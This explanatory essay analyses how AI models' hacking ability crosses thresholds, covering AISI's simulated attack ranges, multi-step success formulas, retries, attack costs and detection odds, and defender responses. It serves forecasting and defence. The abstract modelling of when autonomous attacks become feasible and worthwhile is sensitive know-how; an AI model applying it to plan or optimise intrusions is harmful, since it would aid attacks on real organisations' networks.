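The next large change came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) says the range took five months to build and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI sees an acceleration since April and no evidence that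 it will slow.

The result shows that security skills kept improving after Mythos Preview, so the April jump was not an isolated one. It is weaker evidence that the trend has become steeper, because a test that one model always fails and the next always passes shows which model is better but not by how much. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or larger budgets could improve it.

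The conditions also favored the models in some ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organizations on security, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

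A restricted release keeps these skills out of general reach only until open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, catch up. In July, AISI found them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on short security tasks, but on the longer ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026, much sooner than Fox's guess of one to two years. Haigh expects open models to match the two Astra models during 2027, and advises organizations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier.

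## The lock-picking analogy: steady skill, sudden success

Imagine a lock-picker whose skill improves by the same small amount every month, in a town where every door has the same grade of lock. For nineteen months, the lock-picker can't open any door. In the twentieth, the lock-picker becomes skilled enough to open all of them. A chart of the lock-picker's skill would show a straight line, while a chart of the doors they can open would stay flat and then jump.

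Several commentators saw this threshold effect in Mythos Preview's hacking. The analogy suits software because many computers run the same program, so one working exploit can be used against all of them.

The flat stretch explains why people are surprised. jzhao.xyz's *Step changes from steady progress* points out that while skill is far below the required level, years of improvement look like no change, and people mistake the slow approach for a wide margin of safety. Fox recalls that skeptics long dismissed AI hacking as "just benchmarks", which sounded defensible for a time. *Quick thoughts about Mythos* describes the arrival of working exploits as "gradually, then suddenly".

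Programming may have gone through a similar change. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that AI went from somewhat useful to programmers in February 2025, with Claude 3.7, to revolutionizing their work in November, with Claude Opus 4.5. Earlier coding agents made errors that led to more errors, and the newer ones were reliable enough to avoid this. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises about 10 points in nine months, so the change did not require unusually fast growth in general capability. But these descriptions are one writer's judgment, and a graded measure of usefulness might show a less abrupt change.

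### Tasks with many steps

Few real tasks go from impossible to easy at one exact level of skill. Even on ARC-AGI, where scores rise steeply, going from 20% to 80% takes about a year of progress. The lock-picking effect is stronger when a task has many steps and one failure ruins the whole attempt.

If a task has n steps, and a model succeeds at each with probability p regardless of how the others went, then

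chance of completing the task = pⁿ

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1 in 4 billion |
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

A model can improve from 50% to 90% on each step and still almost never complete the 32-step task. Nearly all of the improvement on the full task comes from the last few percentage points of per-step success.

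A model that succeeds at each step with probability p has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/(1 − p) steps in a row. That is about 7 steps at an error rate of 10% per step, 69 at 1%, and 693 at 0.1%. Raising step success from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, though the change is barely visible on a chart of step success. If the error rate falls by a constant fraction each year, the feasible task length grows exponentially, which is the pattern METR finds in time horizons.

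By the same formula, if errors halve every 131 days, to match METR's doubling time, the chance of completing a task rises from 20% to 80% in just over a year, however many steps the task has. Having many steps therefore hides early progress but doesn't make the later rise sudden.

### Retries

Retries can make the change much quicker. If one attempt succeeds with probability q, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

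A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. With errors halving every 131 days, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts rises from 20% to 80% in about three and a half months, compared with a year for a single attempt. Companies often release frontier models a few months apart, so one model may usually fail and the next usually succeed.

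This calculation is valid only if someone can recognize a success, which is easy in computer security because an exploit either works or doesn't. The attempts also have to be independent, and they usually aren't, because a model that misunderstands a problem once will often misunderstand it again.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI many chances to submit an answer to each task. On average, the later submissions added 6 points to the score on FrontierMath, 10 on a set of command-line tasks and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't.

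McFadyen and colleagues also took a fixed budget of tokens and compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. Splitting the budget raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 50% to 78% on a medical benchmark, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. If every problem had been equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts at 62.5% would have solved nearly everything. Shorter attempts explain part of the shortfall, and the rest probably comes from problems that a model keeps failing. The 88% is therefore a best case. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, on which the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

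### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt. Because no earlier model had finished, nobody could fit a trend line to the number of finished attempts. Mythos Preview was only slightly ahead of the trend in the average number of steps completed.

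The step formula can connect the two measures. If each attempt ends at the first step the model can't get past, then

average steps completed = p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

For each average that AISI reported, the table gives the value of p that would produce it and the share of finished attempts that would result.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, early version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
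| Chance of getting past each step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Finished attempts, by the formula | 22% | 46% |
| Finished attempts, in the test | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

By this estimate, Mythos Preview made about half as many errors per step as Opus 4.6. That is a real improvement, but calling Mythos Preview "the first model to finish" makes the improvement sound larger than it was. A model with Opus 4.6's estimated ability would finish at least one of ten attempts about 91% of the time.

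Both models did worse than the formula predicted. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but the later steps may also be harder than the earlier ones. The formula treats every step as equally hard, while a real attack has easy stretches and a few hard obstacles.

### Is the suddenness only in the measure?

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in April that Mythos Preview's hacking mostly reflected continuous improvement. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Alexander imagines an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year. If the benchmark is the share of IQ-120 tasks the AI can do, the score goes from 0% to 100% in year 20. Anybody can make steady progress look sudden by choosing a benchmark like this.

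Alexander cited scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, which had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. This shows that progress before Mythos Preview was gradual, but it is little help in judging the size of the last step, because Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI.

AI researchers had a similar debate a few years earlier. Some had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the suddenness might come from the scoring. As *Why science fiction scenarios of AI’s emergent behavior* explains, the error rate per token falls slowly as models grow, but a score that counts only perfect answers can turn this into a sudden jump. The essay compares such a score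 to a combination lock, which requires many items to be right at once. As with steps in a task, the probabilities multiply, so a model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces a perfect ten-token answer 11% of the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the jumps turned into smooth curves.

More recent results partly support them. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as unlocked if a model solved it in at least two of five attempts. In their analysis, newer models unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks. A gradual rise in success rates could produce this pattern, even though it looks like the arrival of new abilities. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would unlock it about 2% of the time, and a model with a 50% chance would unlock it about 81% of the time.

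Reasoning models don't fit the 2023 account as well. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a smooth fall in errors per token lay beneath the jumps, but o1 scored far higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. A forecaster who tracked only text-prediction errors would have missed that gain, so a smooth curve is useful only if it measures the right skill.

### When pass or fail is what matters

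Zvi accepts Alexander's point about charts but not the conclusion that the suddenness is unimportant. Sometimes the tasks people care about require a certain level of skill, so a fairly continuous gain has a sudden effect in the world. For example, knowing that an attacker's average skill rose by the usual amount doesn't help a bank determine whether the attacker can get in.

Zvi borrows a metaphor from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in which each rung of a ladder holds five times as much gold as the last, but one rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which. Replacing the rungs with a smooth slope would not make the climb safer. Zvi's other example is a car that goes faster with more fuel until the engine explodes. He thinks AI that automates AI research could also arrive suddenly in practice, even if the underlying progress is continuous.

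The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. The smooth measure is better for forecasting the next model, since only it has a trend, but someone deciding whether a network is safe needs to know whether today's models can break into it. Zvi also thinks Mythos Preview was an unusually large step in both underlying ability and what that ability made possible.

Some tests can measure both partial progress and full success. ExploitBench, the test on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 points per flaw for the capabilities a model gains on the way to full control. Epoch AI uses the average share of points earned, while someone interested only in completed attacks would count the flaws on which a model earned all 16.

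### Where the analogy fails

In the story every door has the same lock, but real targets vary widely in strength. If the town's locks were spread evenly over twenty grades, a lock-picker who gained one grade a month would open another 5% of the doors each month, with no sudden change. Much of the hacking evidence looks gradual in this way. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. Mythos Preview, a model far ahead of its predecessors, exploited fewer than half of the flaws in Anthropic's Firefox test, even though the flaws looked about equally hard.

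Unlike a half-picked lock, a partly completed attack may be useful. A model that has completed 28 of 32 steps may already have useful access, and a person could take over from there. Zvi notes that someone attacking a well-defended target wouldn't normally leave the whole job to the model.

Suppose a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is 3.4% alone and 37% if a person can fix up to two failures. Models can therefore become useful to skilled attackers well before they can complete an attack alone, so the threshold is less sharp than it appears in a test without human help.

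Defenders can also change the locks. In an article also carried by TechNode Global, Gostev, an expert at the security company Kaspersky, compares Mythos to a case from 1851, when the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs picked two British locks considered secure. One was the Bramah lock, which had hung in a London shop window for 61 years with a reward of 200 guineas for anyone who could pick it. The other was Chubb's Detector lock. Chubb promised redesigns.

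Software makers can fix a flaw faster than Chubb could replace a lock, because they can send the fix to every user at once, but users still have to install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, according to Help Net Security. Schneier on Security predicts more danger in the short term. In the long term, it predicts an advantage for defenders, because AI that gets better at writing software will also write more secure software.

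Zvi discusses a similar forecast by Jacob Gloudemans, in which attackers can no longer hoard exploits because defenders fix flaws so quickly. An attacker then has to use an exploit immediately or lose it, and most attackers have no particular target in mind on a given day. Zvi doubts the forecast's assumptions, including that defenders do well where it matters and that the supply of exploits is limited. He adds that faster fixes could instead lead an intelligence agency to use an exploit it would once have kept in reserve for years.

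Attempts also cost money. If attempts are independent, the average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. At $168 per attempt, a model that always succeeds costs $168 per break-in, one that succeeds 10% of the time costs $1,680, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time costs $168,000. An attacker who expects to gain $10,000 would find the first two worthwhile but not the third. A fall in price can therefore move a model past the point where attacks become worthwhile, without any change in its skill.

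The $168 is the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a time of 15.4 hours for that model, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the pass rate can't separate them, but the newer one took less than half the time and money. Progress continues after the lock opens, and cost and time are two measures that can show it.

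Failed attempts can also alert defenders, but AISI's earlier ranges did not penalize a model for actions that would set off alarms. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of working, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 36%, even with unlimited attempts, compared with 88% over 20 attempts if none were detected.

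### Can anyone predict the threshold?

To predict from a trend line when models will reach a threshold, a forecaster needs to know how fast skill is rising and how much skill the task requires. The second is usually harder to estimate. If the required level is uncertain by 5 ECI points either way, then at the recent pace the predicted date is uncertain by about four months either way, even if the trend line is perfect.

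Partial results can narrow this down. In February, Opus 4.6 had never finished The Last Ones, but its average of 16 steps already implied about a one-in-five chance of finishing. Anyone who applied the step formula would have expected that model or the next to finish, even though the counts of finished attempts were all zero.

AISI's own forecast for Zero Energy was much less accurate. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI chief executive Henry de Zoete wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, says that AISI had kept raising its forecasts of cyber progress during the year and that the models still outpaced them.

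An ordinary rise in step-by-step reliability doesn't easily explain the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Those runs are compatible with a true success rate for Astra as low as 76%. Even at that rate, if Sol's success rate was below 10%, errors per step must have fallen at least 8.5-fold, whatever the number of steps. If errors per step halve every 131 days, a drop that size would take 13 months.

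Skill may have jumped, or the range may have had a single hard obstacle that Astra could get past and Sol could not. AISI's observations give some support to the second explanation, since both Astra models ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. A trend in average reliability gives little warning of when a model will get past such an obstacle.

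The configuration mistake in the range may also have helped, since Help Net Security reports that it let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In the step formula, skipping steps raises the chance of success. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 32 steps in 19% of attempts and 22 steps in 32%. But the shortcut alone can't explain why Sol failed every time on the same range.

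Zvi writes that he and others had expected something like Mythos Preview fairly soon, but that its timing and suddenness were surprising, apparently even to Anthropic. In May, after both models had exceeded AISI's trend, AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

Larger test budgets can give earlier warning of new capabilities. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. A test that stops sooner can record a failure where a well-funded attacker would succeed, so scores may stay at zero for months after models become able to do the task.
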